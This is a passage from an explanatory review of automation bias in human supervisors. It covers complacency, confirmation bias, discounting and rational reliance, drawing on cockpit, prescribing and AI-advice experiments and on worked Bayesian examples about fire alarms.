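Their case begins with how much time checking can take. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports an experiment in which 120 medical students prescribed drugs on a simulated computer system. When the students had no software to warn them about unsafe prescriptions, those who consulted the drug reference spent about 34 percent of their working time reading it.

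Supervisors usually have other uses for that time. A pilot who is comparing oil pressures is not watching the airspeed.

People have less reason to check an aid that is usually right. In Skitka's first experiment, 88 of the aid's 94 directives were right, so a student who obeyed without looking at the gauges saved effort every time and went wrong about one time in sixteen.

The supervisor therefore never processes the contrary cue, and obeys the alarm because nothing they have taken in contradicts it.

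This last step is the weakest. People who want to save effort could skip the check for a trivial message but still make it for an engine fire, and so catch the errors that matter most. The explanation holds only if people skip checks fairly indiscriminately, out of habit. Parasuraman and Manzey's model describes how such a habit could form.

### How skipping checks becomes a habit

The model starts with what Parasuraman and Manzey call complacency potential, a supervisor's tendency to pay less attention when working with a particular automated system. This tendency depends on the system, including how reliable and consistent it is and how much of the work it takes over, and on the person, including their attitude to technology.

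Whether the tendency affects behaviour depends on the situation. A pilot inclined to leave the engines to the computer may still scan the engine gauges on a quiet flight, but may read fewer of them, or read them less attentively, when air traffic control changes the route and the weather gets worse.

A lapse of attention usually does no harm, because the aid is usually right. When the aid is wrong, the lapse can lead to either an omission error or a commission error.

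The uneventful flight strengthens the tendency that led the pilot to skip the gauges. Nothing went wrong, so skipping them next time seems a little safer. Parasuraman and Manzey compare this to "learned carelessness", in which people become careless because carelessness has had no consequences so far. But when the pilot notices that the aid has failed, the tendency weakens and the pilot checks more again.

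The two loops do not have equal opportunities to operate. A pilot who checks every warning will discover each false one, but after they stop checking, they will discover only those that cause visible trouble. They therefore miss some of the evidence that would correct the habit. Practice with a reliable aid also consists mostly of uneventful flights. This may be why the review found complacency in experts as well as beginners, and why simple practice did not remove it.

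On the other hand, a failure that people notice seems to have a strong effect. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues found that failures of the aid affected students more than good experience with it did.

### Failures that people miss when they are busy

The best-known evidence for the model concerns malfunctions that an automated monitor fails to detect. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a desktop flight simulation for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for malfunctions in the aircraft's systems. The routine detected only some of the malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the ones it missed.

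The automated routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and alternated between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant routine were substantially worse at catching its failures than those with the alternating one. But when watching the systems was their only task, participants caught the failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was.

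The contrast between one task and several strongly supports the idea that tasks compete for attention. When monitoring was their only task, participants noticed the malfunctions, so they were clearly able to detect them and didn't find monitoring too dull to keep doing. They stopped noticing when they also had to steer an aircraft. The delay of about 20 minutes also fits the feedback loop better than a fixed trait, since a person who is careless by nature should be careless from the start.

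The experiment gives less support to the idea that reliability itself causes complacency, because the constant condition included routines that were consistently poor. Perhaps consistency matters more than quality. People may settle into a fixed pattern of looking when a routine's performance never changes, whether good or poor, while a routine that becomes noticeably worse every ten minutes keeps reminding them to watch it. The experiment also did not involve commission errors, since nobody had to decide whether a warning was true.

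Other findings on competing tasks are mixed. Manzey and colleagues describe a process-control experiment by Lorenz and others (2002) in which one aid carried out all the repairs unless the operator vetoed them. People using it spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people who had to do the repairs by hand, as one would expect if repairs competed with checking. But the two conditions also differed in time pressure, and practice had strong effects, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the repair work.

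*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports that neither interruptions nor more complex tasks changed the rate of automation bias errors. Interruptions are a weak test of competition for attention, so this result counts less against the withdrawn-attention account than it first appears to. Participants could stop prescribing, deal with the interruption and return to a screen that still showed their half-finished orders, whereas a pilot has to keep flying the aircraft while reading a gauge.

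In Skitka's first experiment, students with the aid and students without it did not differ significantly in how well they tracked the drifting circle, and the two groups rated the work as equally difficult. The tracking result is more awkward, because the aided students should have tracked the circle better if they had moved their attention to it from the gauges. Either they did not use the attention they withdrew from the gauges to track the circle, or they withdrew too little to measurably improve their tracking.

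### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses in training

Bahner and colleagues directly tested the link between checking and commission errors. They studied 24 engineering students in two four-hour laboratory sessions, and later excluded one for not following instructions. In the first session, the students learned to find and repair faults in AutoCAMS by themselves. In the second, they trained with the automated aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred, and then worked with it for another 100 minutes.

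The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. In training, the aid worked perfectly for half of the students and gave no alarm for two of the ten faults for the other half. Students in the second group wrote down every fault they noticed, and the experimenter told them after each 20-minute unit how they had done, so that nobody could overlook a missed alarm.

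This experience made the students more watchful while the aid was silent. In the two minutes before each fault, they opened 19.06 readings a minute, compared with 14.43 for the students who had only been warned. At the first silent fault of the main session, 18.2 percent of the students with this experience made an omission error, compared with 80 percent of those who had only been warned.

The same experience did not improve how they treated the aid's diagnoses. Students in both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings before ordering a repair. When the aid finally gave a wrong diagnosis, 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost equal numbers in each group.

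The two errors come from skipping different checks. A student has to look at the readings while everything seems normal to catch a silent fault, and at particular readings after an alarm to catch a wrong diagnosis. The students learned from the missed alarms that silence might not mean safety. But every diagnosis the aid gave in training was correct, so they had no experience that would make them doubt one.

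The equal rates of commission errors are less informative than they seem, because both groups had met two missed alarms in the main session before the wrong diagnosis arrived. Students who had met none in training had therefore largely caught up. A better comparison is how the groups checked the first nine diagnoses, before the missed alarms and the wrong diagnosis, and they did not differ there either. With about a dozen students in each group, however, the researchers could easily have overlooked a modest difference. More strikingly, the aid had missed a fault immediately before it gave the wrong diagnosis, and about three-quarters of the students still believed that diagnosis.

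Bahner and Manzey had run a companion experiment with Hueper, which they appear to have first presented in 2006 and published in full in 2008. All 24 participants again heard that the aid could fail, but this time the failures that half of them experienced in training were wrong diagnoses. Those participants checked later diagnoses more thoroughly than the others. They did not look at the readings more often than the others while the aid was silent, but that finding came from an exploratory analysis.

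The experiments suggest that people judge an aid's functions separately. Bahner and colleagues contrast this with an earlier finding by Muir and Moray that distrust of one function spreads to others. Complacency can also be selective. The students who made commission errors had stopped making one kind of check but had not lost interest in the system as a whole. They had been no less watchful than the other students while the aid was silent, and had made no more omission errors.

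In the companion experiment, five of the 24 participants (21 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis. It is unclear why this is so much lower than 74 percent. Training with wrong diagnoses probably helped, but it is unlikely to be the whole reason, because even if all five came from the untrained half, they would make up about 42 percent of it. Both figures are also very uncertain. Five out of 24, for example, is compatible with a true rate from about 7 to 42 percent. Manzey and colleagues later wrote that between 21 and 75 percent of participants made the error, which is best read as two very different results from small samples.

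The experiments' results are more consistent on what preceded the errors. In both, most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked it fully. In the one with missed alarms, about 80 percent of those who erred had left relevant readings unopened, while the rest had opened all of them. Earlier checking habits mattered too. Over the first nine faults, when the aid was still right every time, the students who would later follow the wrong diagnosis opened 49 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 89 percent for those who would later reject it.

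The researchers measured this checking before the error, so the error cannot have caused it. But something else could have caused both. A student who had not fully understood the life-support system would not know which readings could confirm or rule out a diagnosis, and so would open fewer of them and be easier to mislead. Only six students rejected the wrong diagnosis, so a few especially able ones could account for much of the gap.

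Neither experiment included students who worked without an aid, so neither can show that the aid reduced checking. The prescribing experiment can, because the same students worked with and without software alerts. When the alerts were correct, students who used the drug reference spent 18.2 percent of their time on it, roughly half of what they spent without alerts. They still looked up the dangerous drug about as often as they did without alerts. An alert seems to draw attention to the drug it names and let people neglect the others, which saves time as long as the alert names the right drug.

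When the alerts were wrong, fewer students looked up the dangerous drug than when they had no alerts. Students who refused a safe drug because of a false alert had spent 23.6 percent of their time on the reference, compared with 29.7 percent for those who did not make this error. The researchers thought the reduced checking very likely caused the errors.

### Handing responsibility to the aid

People may also stop checking because they no longer regard it as their job. People tend to feel less obliged to do something when others share the duty, which psychologists call diffusion of responsibility. This can reduce effort on tasks much like a supervisor's. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski (1989), in which people working in groups of three made more than twice as many errors in detecting brief flashes on a screen as when working alone. An automated aid might have the same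 effect as the other group members.

After the first W/PANES experiment, Skitka asked the students who had the aid whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and for the map. She also asked how hard they had tried, whether the aid had helped them respond accurately, and how often they thought it had failed. The table shows how 39 students' answers correlated with the number of errors they made.

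| What the student reported | Omission errors | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The aid let me off-load responsibility | 0.44 | 0.66 |
| The aid helped me respond accurately | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| I tried to improve and respond faster | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Share of events the aid missed | −0.32 | −0.28 |
| Share of inappropriate directives | −0.35 | −0.44 |

A correlation of 0.66 is high for a questionnaire, although with 39 students the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.43 to 0.81. Withdrawn attention explains the correlation more easily than discounting does, because a student who had watched the gauges carefully and then dismissed their readings would be unlikely to say that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges.

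Handing over responsibility may not have caused the errors. The students answered after the last trial, and someone who had spent an hour obeying the aid might simply have been describing what they had done. The answers about responsibility and accuracy may also both reflect a general liking for the aid. Reported effort was almost unrelated to commission errors, so it's unlikely that these students didn't care about the task. However, the effort questions asked about tracking and quick responses, not about checking.

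The feedback model predicts the negative correlations in the last two rows, although those for missed events were not statistically significant. Skitka mistakenly reverses the relationship in the summary, stating that the students who considered the aid most reliable were the least likely to err.

Students who made more commission errors also tended to find the tasks less difficult. If overload caused the errors, the struggling students should have made the most. But here too, causation could run the other way, since the tasks become easier for anyone who stops checking the gauges.

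The 48 pairs in Skitka's second experiment made about as many errors as the 48 students who worked alone. This does not show whether shared responsibility adds to the problem, because the error counts would be similar whether the second student made no difference or helped just enough to offset both students relaxing.

### How much checking is enough

Calling any of these people complacent assumes that they should have checked more. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that a missed failure is not enough to justify that assumption. Anyone with several instruments to watch must look away from each some of the time, and will miss some failures even on the best possible schedule. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, and the best use of a pilot's time is to look at that gauge every 30 seconds. The pilot will miss two out of three such faults without being complacent.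 To demonstrate complacency, researchers would have to show that the pilot looked at the gauge less often than was optimal.

The objection applies most directly to the 1993 experiment, where Parasuraman and colleagues inferred complacency from how many failures people missed. The people with the alternating routine missed fewer, but that does not show that the others were complacent, because it may be right to look more often at a routine that repeatedly gets worse.

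Bahner and colleagues, who cite Moray and Inagaki, used a verification score that compares people's checking with a normative standard, the readings relevant to each diagnosis. A low score is evidence of too little checking even if the aid is right and no error follows. The score therefore addresses the criticism that researchers had inferred complacency from errors alone.

It meets only part of the objection, because the standard ignores the time and effort that checks take. Suppose that a full check takes 15 seconds and that accepting a wrong diagnosis wastes 60 seconds on a useless repair. If only time matters, checking is worthwhile only when the aid is wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Students who opened half of the relevant readings might then have been checking too much. But they had been warned to cross-check the aid, and they checked less than that warning required.

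*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides a standard for how people should divide their attention. It models a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention among them. The division with the lowest penalty was the same however reliable the automation was. If that is correct, people in this simulation had no good reason to watch reliable automation less closely than unreliable automation.

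When the model was applied to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation did divide their attention less efficiently. But they became more efficient over time, which the article describes as inconsistent with complacency as the cause of their poor monitoring. The improvement is also hard to reconcile with the feedback loop, since uneventful experience should have made their monitoring worse. The result depends on the penalties assigned in the model, which are specific to one simulation. A similar model for AutoCAMS would have to weigh the time each reading takes against the damage a wrong repair can do. Without one, the students' scores establish that they checked too little to be certain of a diagnosis, but not that certainty was worth the time.

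## The case for confirmation bias and discounting

Some people check an aid's output and still follow it when it is wrong. In Bahner and colleagues' experiment, about a fifth of the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every relevant reading first. Withdrawn attention can explain those students only if they looked at the readings without taking them in. The rival view is that they took the readings in, but the aid's diagnosis changed how they judged them.

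On this view, an alarm gives the pilot a hypothesis, such as that the right engine is on fire, before any other evidence arrives. The pilot then uses that hypothesis to decide which gauges matter, what an odd reading means and how much a normal one counts. Looking at more gauges may not help, because the pilot uses the same hypothesis to interpret each new reading.

In a review, the psychologist Raymond Nickerson divided confirmation bias into biased search, interpretation and memory. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) lists four conditions that Nickerson says strengthen it: a firm commitment to the first belief, ambiguous evidence, a credible source and a personal motive for reaching one conclusion. A cockpit fire message comes from a credible source, and a pilot who has begun to shut down an engine is committed. But a normal engine temperature is hardly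 ambiguous, so pilots should be more likely to misinterpret a vibration or a smell than a number on a display.

### Four claims under one name

"Confirmation bias" can refer to four different claims about the pilot and the temperature gauge. In selective search, the pilot looks only for evidence of fire. In biased reading, the pilot reads a normal temperature as high. In discounting, the pilot reads the temperature correctly but gives it too little weight, perhaps assuming that the sensor has failed. In biased recall, the pilot reads the temperature correctly but later remembers it as high.

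According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, one motive for discounting is that people may perceive the system as superior to their own judgement.

The claims predict different behaviour towards a contrary cue:

| Claim | Checking | Time spent on the cue | Report straight afterwards | Report much later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective search | Skips the cue but checks readings expected to support the aid | None | Did not look | Did not look |
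| Biased reading | Checks the cue | Short, because nothing seems wrong | Wrong, in the aid's favour | Wrong, in the aid's favour |
| Discounting | Checks the cue | Long, if the person stops to explain the conflict | Right | Right |
| Biased recall | Checks the cue | No clear prediction | Right | Wrong, in the aid's favour |

Selective search is hard to distinguish from withdrawn attention because both leave the contrary cue unchecked. If search were selective, people would keep making the checks that tend to support the aid and drop the others. But this pattern is often impossible because people cannot know before making a check whether it will support the aid. An engine's temperature gauge, for example, can support or contradict a fire warning, so a pilot who looks at it expecting a high temperature has still made a good test.

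### Pilots with a hypothesis of their own

Pilots made many such tests in an experiment without any automated aid. Smith, Giffin and colleagues (1986), in *Modeling Fault Diagnosis as the Activation and Use of a Frame System*, read 26 pilots a scenario about an aircraft in cloud that was gaining speed and losing height, although its artificial horizon showed level flight. In fact, the vacuum pump that drives the artificial horizon had failed, and the aircraft was descending in a left bank. The pilots thought aloud and asked for any readings they wanted. The researchers analysed 20 of the pilots, 11 of whom found the failed pump.

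Most of the pilots quickly settled on one hypothesis but also tested it. Seven first suspected the pitot-static system, which uses air pressure to measure airspeed and altitude, and all soon asked for information that led them to reject the idea. Pilots who suspected ice asked for the outside temperature, learned that it was too warm for ice, and moved on. Smith and colleagues contrast this with laboratory studies in which people rarely sought evidence that could refute their hypotheses. They suggest the pilots' knowledge helped, because someone who knows how a fault should affect the instruments knows where to check for it.

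Three pilots behaved as confirmation bias predicts. They assumed the aircraft was descending straight ahead, looked for causes of a straight descent, and never checked the assumption. One later described picturing a turn-and-bank indicator that showed "straight and level", although the researchers had given no reading for that instrument.

Another pilot repeated aloud that the airspeed was increasing. Less than 30 seconds later, the pilot recalled it as constant, which fitted a theory that the aircraft was descending with its nose level. This is a nearly pure case of biased recall, because the pilot had registered the cue correctly and the memory changed before there was any decision that needed defending. However, this is only one pilot, who heard the reading instead of seeing it on a gauge that remained in view.

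### Seeing the picture one expects

Mosier's 2009 article, *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, suggests how experienced pilots could come to see evidence that isn't there. It contrasts searching for coherence among cockpit readings with a correspondence strategy, in which a pilot judges the outside world from several fallible cues, such as the apparent size and angle of a runway.

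Experienced pilots can often judge the outside world by intuition, because they recognise familiar patterns. Mosier argues that electronic data need slower, step-by-step analysis, because one wrong detail can invalidate a picture that otherwise looks right. In 1992, for example, an Airbus A320 crashed into mountains near Strasbourg. Investigators believed the crew had intended to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but in the active mode the setting "–33" commanded a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The cockpit looks much the same in either case, so a pilot expecting a normal approach could easily see one.

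Mosier thinks modern displays add to the problem because their pictures and colours encourage a quick, intuitive look, when pilots need to analyse the data behind them. On this account, a fire message could bring to mind the whole familiar pattern of an engine fire, including the high temperature.

This explains why a false picture might seem convincing, but not when it replaces the evidence. A pilot might misread the temperature, or might glance at the display and never check the temperature. Mosier's definition of automation bias, in which automated information replaces vigilant information seeking, fits the second pilot better. Experienced pilots also don't always rely on intuition. Jacobson and Mosier (2004) found that pilots' incident reports about equipment problems tended to describe checking and cross-checking indicators, although reports written afterwards may make this process sound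 more orderly than it was.

Parasuraman and Manzey favoured an attentional theory, yet they took phantom memory as support for confirmation bias. Inattention alone predicts gaps in memory, but the pilots who shut down the healthy engine reported specific signs that agreed with the alarm. A belief that the engine was on fire would explain the agreement. But the false memories may have formed only after the shutdown, so confirmation bias could explain them even if the pilots shut down the engine because they had not checked.

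### Wrong advice about ice

A contrary cue should be harder to avoid if people can feel it than if they have to look for it. Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested pilots with an aid for handling ice on an aircraft. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe the set-up in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 landing approaches in a moving simulator, which reproduced what a pilot would feel, such as shaking in the airframe or the controls. Ice formed on the wings in eight approaches and on the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the tail, in another eight.

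Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that recommended what to do. The information was right 70 percent of the time. Errors about the ice's location are dangerous because wing and tailplane icing can require opposite responses. A pilot normally lowers the nose to recover from a wing stall, a sudden loss of lift, but raises it to recover from a tailplane stall.

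Pilots stalled in 30 percent of cases without an aid, 18.08 percent with accurate information, and 88.89 percent with inaccurate information.

The motion the pilots felt contradicted the wrong advice, so this looks like discounting. Unaided pilots avoided a stall 70 percent of the time, which shows that the aircraft's behaviour provided useful evidence. Pilots who received wrong advice avoided one only 11 percent of the time, so the advice somehow stopped them from using that evidence.

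The pilots may have recognised that the shaking contradicted the display and trusted the display anyway, which would be discounting. They may have taken the shaking as a sign of the kind of ice the display indicated, which would be confirmation bias. Or they may not have noticed the shaking while busy flying the approach. The number of stalls does not show which of these happened.

The pilots may not have known what their sensations meant. Bragg and colleagues describe changes in an iced aircraft's performance and control as "difficult to sense". In their survey of regional airline pilots, 93 percent of the 386 who replied said they detected and diagnosed ice mainly by looking for it. Relatively few mentioned signs such as lost airspeed or unusual adjustments by the autopilot. A shaking aircraft is hard to miss altogether, so perhaps the most likely failure is that pilots noticed the shaking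 but did not recognise which kind of ice it indicated. If so, they did not discount a cue they had understood.

Sarter and Schroeder also found that wrong information did the most harm on command displays. This fits poorly with the view that the aid misleads people by supplying a hypothesis. On that view, a status display, which gives a diagnosis, should mislead pilots at least as badly as a command display, which gives an action. The result makes more sense if pilots with command displays simply carried out the recommended action, while those with status displays still had to think about what to do and so had another chance to notice the conflict.

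Wrong information also did more harm when the icing was unfamiliar. Nickerson's point about ambiguous evidence would explain this, since unfamiliar symptoms are easier to fit to a wrong diagnosis. The finding fits less well with Mosier's suggestion that experience encourages false coherence, because familiarity seems to have protected the pilots.

Whatever the pilots noticed, they relied on this aid more than it deserved. If the stall rates applied equally to all approaches, an aid that was right 70 percent of the time would produce an average stall rate of:

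0.70 × 18.08 + 0.30 × 88.89 = 39.3 percent

Pilots with no aid did better, at 30 percent. The aid would have had to be right about 83 percent of the time to match them.

### Conflicting indicators and time pressure

When pilots do notice a conflict, they often investigate it. Mosier, Sethi and colleagues (2007), in *What You Don't Know Can Hurt You*, had 93 regional airline pilots diagnose problems in six scenarios by calling up information. They varied the time pressure, whether the indicators conflicted, and whether the first information came from an automated source.

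In Mosier's *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, pilots took longer, checked more information and double-checked more often when information conflicted. This is evidence against routine discounting, because someone who has dismissed a contrary cue has little reason to check it again. Under time pressure, however, the pilots searched less thoroughly, missed relevant information and made less accurate diagnoses, and conflicting information made these effects worse. The simplest explanation is that the pilots did not have time to resolve the conflict, although people in a hurry may also rely more on their first hypothesis.

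The source of the first information made no difference to any of the measures. Confirmation bias can easily explain this, since a hypothesis should influence later judgement whether it comes from a computer or a colleague. If pilots were especially deferential to automation, they should have checked less when the first information was automated. The experiment may have missed a small difference, but it does not support the idea that pilots search less because the first information came from a computer.

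Pilots' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. Those who looked at more information were less confident, though one would expect them to be more confident if they read each new cue as support for their first idea. But the direction of cause is unclear, since pilots may have kept looking because they felt unsure.

Findings on time pressure differ between tasks. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite an experiment in which people disagreed with incorrect AI predictions more often when they had 25 seconds to decide instead of 10. They also cite work by Emely Rosbach and others on pathologists who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample. When an AI system's estimate matched a pathologist's mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, and time pressure weakened this effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* concludes that the influence of time pressure may depend on the task or context.

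### Experiments with AI advice

Recent experiments measure reactions to agreement and disagreement more directly. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues had 81 people read eight short descriptions of symptoms and choose one of three diagnoses for each. A recorded AI voice then confirmed or contradicted the choice, and the participants chose again. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7 percent of trials when the AI disagreed and in 1.2 percent when it agreed.

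That gap shows the advice had influence, but it is weak evidence of bias, because people whose adviser agrees with them have no reason to change their answer. Participants' confidence rose after agreement and barely changed after disagreement, as if they gave more weight to support than to opposition. However, the ratings after disagreement combine people who kept their diagnosis with people who had just switched to a new one, so they don't measure loss of confidence in a single belief. Participants also took longer to decide after a contradiction, much as the pilots did.

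In this experiment people formed a view before seeing the advice, so confirmation bias should have helped them resist wrong advice, whereas in the cockpit the alarm comes first and the same bias should make it harder to resist. Changing the order would test whether confirmation bias causes commission errors. If it does, people should make fewer of them when they commit to a diagnosis before seeing the aid's. *Confirmation bias* (2025), an article on human oversight of AI, lists delaying the system's prediction among the remedies researchers have proposed.

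People who answer before seeing AI advice can be stubborn. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares people at the United States Military Academy with the general public in an identification task. When AI advice contradicted their first answer, both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted incorrect advice. They switched to a wrong answer in 9.0 percent of cases in one group and 3.9 percent in the other. The difference between how often they made each error depends partly on how often the AI was right, because more correct advice gives people more chances to reject it.

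Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, come closest to measuring how people weigh evidence. They showed 290 people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present in each set. Some participants received recommendations from an AI system that was right 70 percent of the time. The researchers then calculated two quantities from signal detection theory, which separates how well people tell two situations apart from how much evidence they require:

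sensitivity: d′ = Z(H) − Z(F)

threshold: c = −0.5 × [Z(H) + Z(F)]

H is the share of real themes that a person accepts, F is the share of false themes they accept, and Z converts each share into a position on the normal curve. Someone who accepts 50 percent of real themes and 10 percent of false ones has a sensitivity of 1.28 and a threshold of 0.64. Someone who accepts 60 percent and 15 percent has almost the same sensitivity, 1.29, but a lower threshold, 0.39. The second person distinguishes real themes from false ones about as well as the first but needs less evidence to accept a theme.

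AI recommendations did not significantly change sensitivity or overall accuracy, but they lowered the threshold by 0.19 compared with having no AI. Recommendations with explanations lowered it by 0.34. People who explored the evidence with AI help but received no recommendation had nearly the same threshold as those without AI. Greater knowledge of the task improved sensitivity but did not protect people from the threshold shift.

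This resembles discounting, but the lower threshold made people readier to say a theme was present, which was not always the AI's answer. Participants without AI were very cautious about accepting themes, so if the AI accepted them more often, people who sometimes copied its answers without studying the words would also have lowered their threshold. A stronger test would be to analyse the trials separately by the AI's recommendation. If people examined the words but weighed them in the AI's favour, their threshold should move towards its recommendation while their sensitivity stayed the same. If they copied the answer without looking, their sensitivity within each set of trials should fall as well.

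## When following the aid is reasonable, and when people simply prefer to act

Requiring less evidence can be reasonable. A pilot who hears a fire alarm should need less additional evidence of a fire than one who hears nothing, because the alarm is itself evidence. Even a supervisor who weighed every cue perfectly would sometimes follow an aid that turned out to be wrong, so a commission error does not by itself show that the supervisor reasoned badly.

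Alberdi and colleagues argue that people often label ordinary decision-making under uncertainty "complacency". Their main example is breast screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. If many of its marks are false but it rarely misses a cancer, an unmarked area probably contains none, and a busy clinician has good reason to search that area less closely. The clinician will then miss some of the cancers the software misses. Clinics can also recall only a limited number of women for further tests. If the marks lead to more recalls, a sensible clinician may demand stronger signs before recalling a woman whose X-ray has no marks. That clinician could miss a few cancers they would have caught without the software, yet miss fewer overall. Alberdi and colleagues call this "normative reliance" because it is consistent with rational decision-making.

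They analyse only omission errors, but similar reasoning applies to commission errors. A fire alarm that almost never sounds without a fire is strong evidence of one, and a pilot may reasonably act on it even when another instrument disagrees. How reasonable this is depends on how often fires occur and how often the alarm and the other instrument are wrong.

### A fire alarm and five normal readings

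The numbers in this example are purely illustrative. Suppose an engine is on fire in 1 of every 100,000 cases. The alarm detects 99 percent of fires, and it sounds falsely in 1 of every 100,000 cases without a fire. When it sounds:

odds of fire = (1 ÷ 99,999) × (0.99 ÷ 0.00001) ≈ 0.99

The first bracket is the odds of a fire before taking the alarm into account, and the second is how many times more often the alarm sounds when there is a fire than when there isn't. Odds of 0.99 to 1 mean a chance of about 50 percent.

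The pilot then checks five instruments, each of which reads normal in 20 percent of real fires and in 99 percent of other cases. If the readings are independent, each normal one multiplies the odds of a fire by 0.20 ÷ 0.99, or about a fifth.

Whether to shut the engine down also depends on how bad each mistake would be. If p is the chance of a fire, shutting down is the better choice when:

p × harm from leaving a burning engine running > (1 − p) × harm from shutting down a healthy one

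The table shows how many times worse a missed fire must be than a needless shutdown for this to hold.

| Normal readings after the alarm | Chance of fire | Shut down if a missed fire is worse by a factor of more than |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 |
| 1 | 17% | 5 |
| 2 | 3.9% | 25 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 123 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 606 |
| 5 | 0.03% | 3,000 |

If a missed fire is 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown, the pilot should shut the engine down after the alarm alone, and even after two normal readings, but not after three or more.

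A pilot who has no chance to look at anything else is therefore right to obey the alarm, but looking first is much better when possible. If a needless shutdown counts as one unit of harm, obeying at once causes 0.50 units on average. Checking all five instruments, and shutting down unless every one reads normal, causes 0.04 units on average plus any harm from the delay. The check is worthwhile unless the delay in a real fire does nearly as much harm as a needless shutdown. With numbers like these, reasonable reliance could excuse a pilot who had no time to look, but not one who had the time and knew how informative the instruments were.

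The result changes greatly if the readings are correlated. Suppose each instrument still reads normal in 20 percent of fires, but in one fire in twenty a shared cause, such as a fault in the unit that feeds them all, keeps all five normal. The chance of a fire after five normal readings is then about 5 percent instead of 0.03 percent, and a pilot who thinks a missed fire is 100 times as bad as a needless shutdown should shut the engine down after all. If the five readings always agreed, they would give no more information than one, and the chance would be 17 percent.

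Some of the pilots who faced the false fire message may have been in a similar position. A pilot who thought there was a one-in-twenty chance that the simulator did not reproduce the signs of a fire would have had good reason to distrust all five indicators at once.

People may also misjudge how much their evidence overlaps with the aid's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models someone who treats overlapping evidence as independent, an error called correlation neglect, and so mistakes agreement for corroboration. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) presents a similar model, in which counting the shared evidence twice can make a person less accurate with AI assistance than without it.

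In a cockpit, this error could make a pilot too quick to dismiss a fire alarm or too quick to believe it. A pilot who treats normal readings from five gauges with a common fault as independent evidence will be too confident that the engine is healthy. If the alarm and the temperature gauge share a faulty sensor, a pilot who sees a high temperature will be too confident that there is a fire. People who double count evidence don't always defer to a machine, either. According to *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), Agarwal and others (2023) found that professional radiologists ignored the overlap between their own information and an AI system's predictions, but also gave those predictions too little weight.

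### How often real alarms are right

The 50 percent chance in the example depends on false alarms being as rare as fires. If false alarms were ten times as common as fires, the chance of a fire after an alarm would be 9 percent. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* describes the same problem in cars, where collisions are so rare that even a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate may give mostly false alarms.

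The example implies about 20 engine alarms per million cases. Eklund (1996), in *Estimated Detection System False Alarms from Cargo Compartment Fire Extinguisher Discharge Statistics*, estimated a similar rate of 23 engine fire alarms per million departures of US commercial jets between 1988 and 1990. The figure comes from counts of discharged extinguishers, so it does not show how many alarms were false. Eklund adds that an engine alarm without a fire may signal dangerous overheating, which could be a reason to shut the engine down.

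False alarms are far more common in cargo compartments. Eklund estimated 88 alarms per million departures there, of which probably no more than 0.5 were genuine. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) later compared false and genuine cargo smoke alarms from 1974 to 1999. A presentation at the International Fire & Cabin Safety Research Conference (2016) quoted a ratio of 200 false alarms to 1 genuine alarm over the most recent five years, and reported that crews still took the actions appropriate to a genuine warning.

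Those crews were probably right to respond, even though almost all of the alarms were false. At 200 false alarms for each genuine one, obeying the alarm makes sense if missing a cargo fire is more than 200 times as bad as responding needlessly, which is easy to believe of a fire in flight. Their responses to false alarms would count as commission errors only if the crews had accessible evidence that there was no fire.

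### Advice that people cannot judge

Supervisors have a further reason to follow an aid if they cannot tell its good advice from its bad. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, imagine an aid that is right 70 percent of the time and a person who is right 60 percent of the time alone. The person considers each recommendation and accepts half of them, but no more often when they are right. Having used up time on the advice, the person then solves only 40 percent of the remaining problems correctly. The result is:

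0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.40 = 55 percent

This is worse than either the aid or the person alone. Some ability to judge the advice helps, but perhaps not enough. If the person accepts 70 percent of the correct recommendations and 30 percent of the wrong ones, accuracy rises to 66 percent, still below the 70 percent from accepting everything. Always accepting is therefore the most accurate of these strategies, even though it leads to a commission error whenever the aid wrongly recommends an action.

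Counting the wrong recommendations that people accept can be a misleading measure of over-reliance. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) compare people with a rational decision-maker who has the same information. A person over-relies only if, when their own judgement differs from the AI's recommendation, they follow the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would. Suppose the person and the AI differ in 100 cases, the AI is right in 80, and nothing distinguishes those 80 from the rest. The rational decision-maker would follow the AI every time, so a person who does the same makes 20 errors without over-relying.

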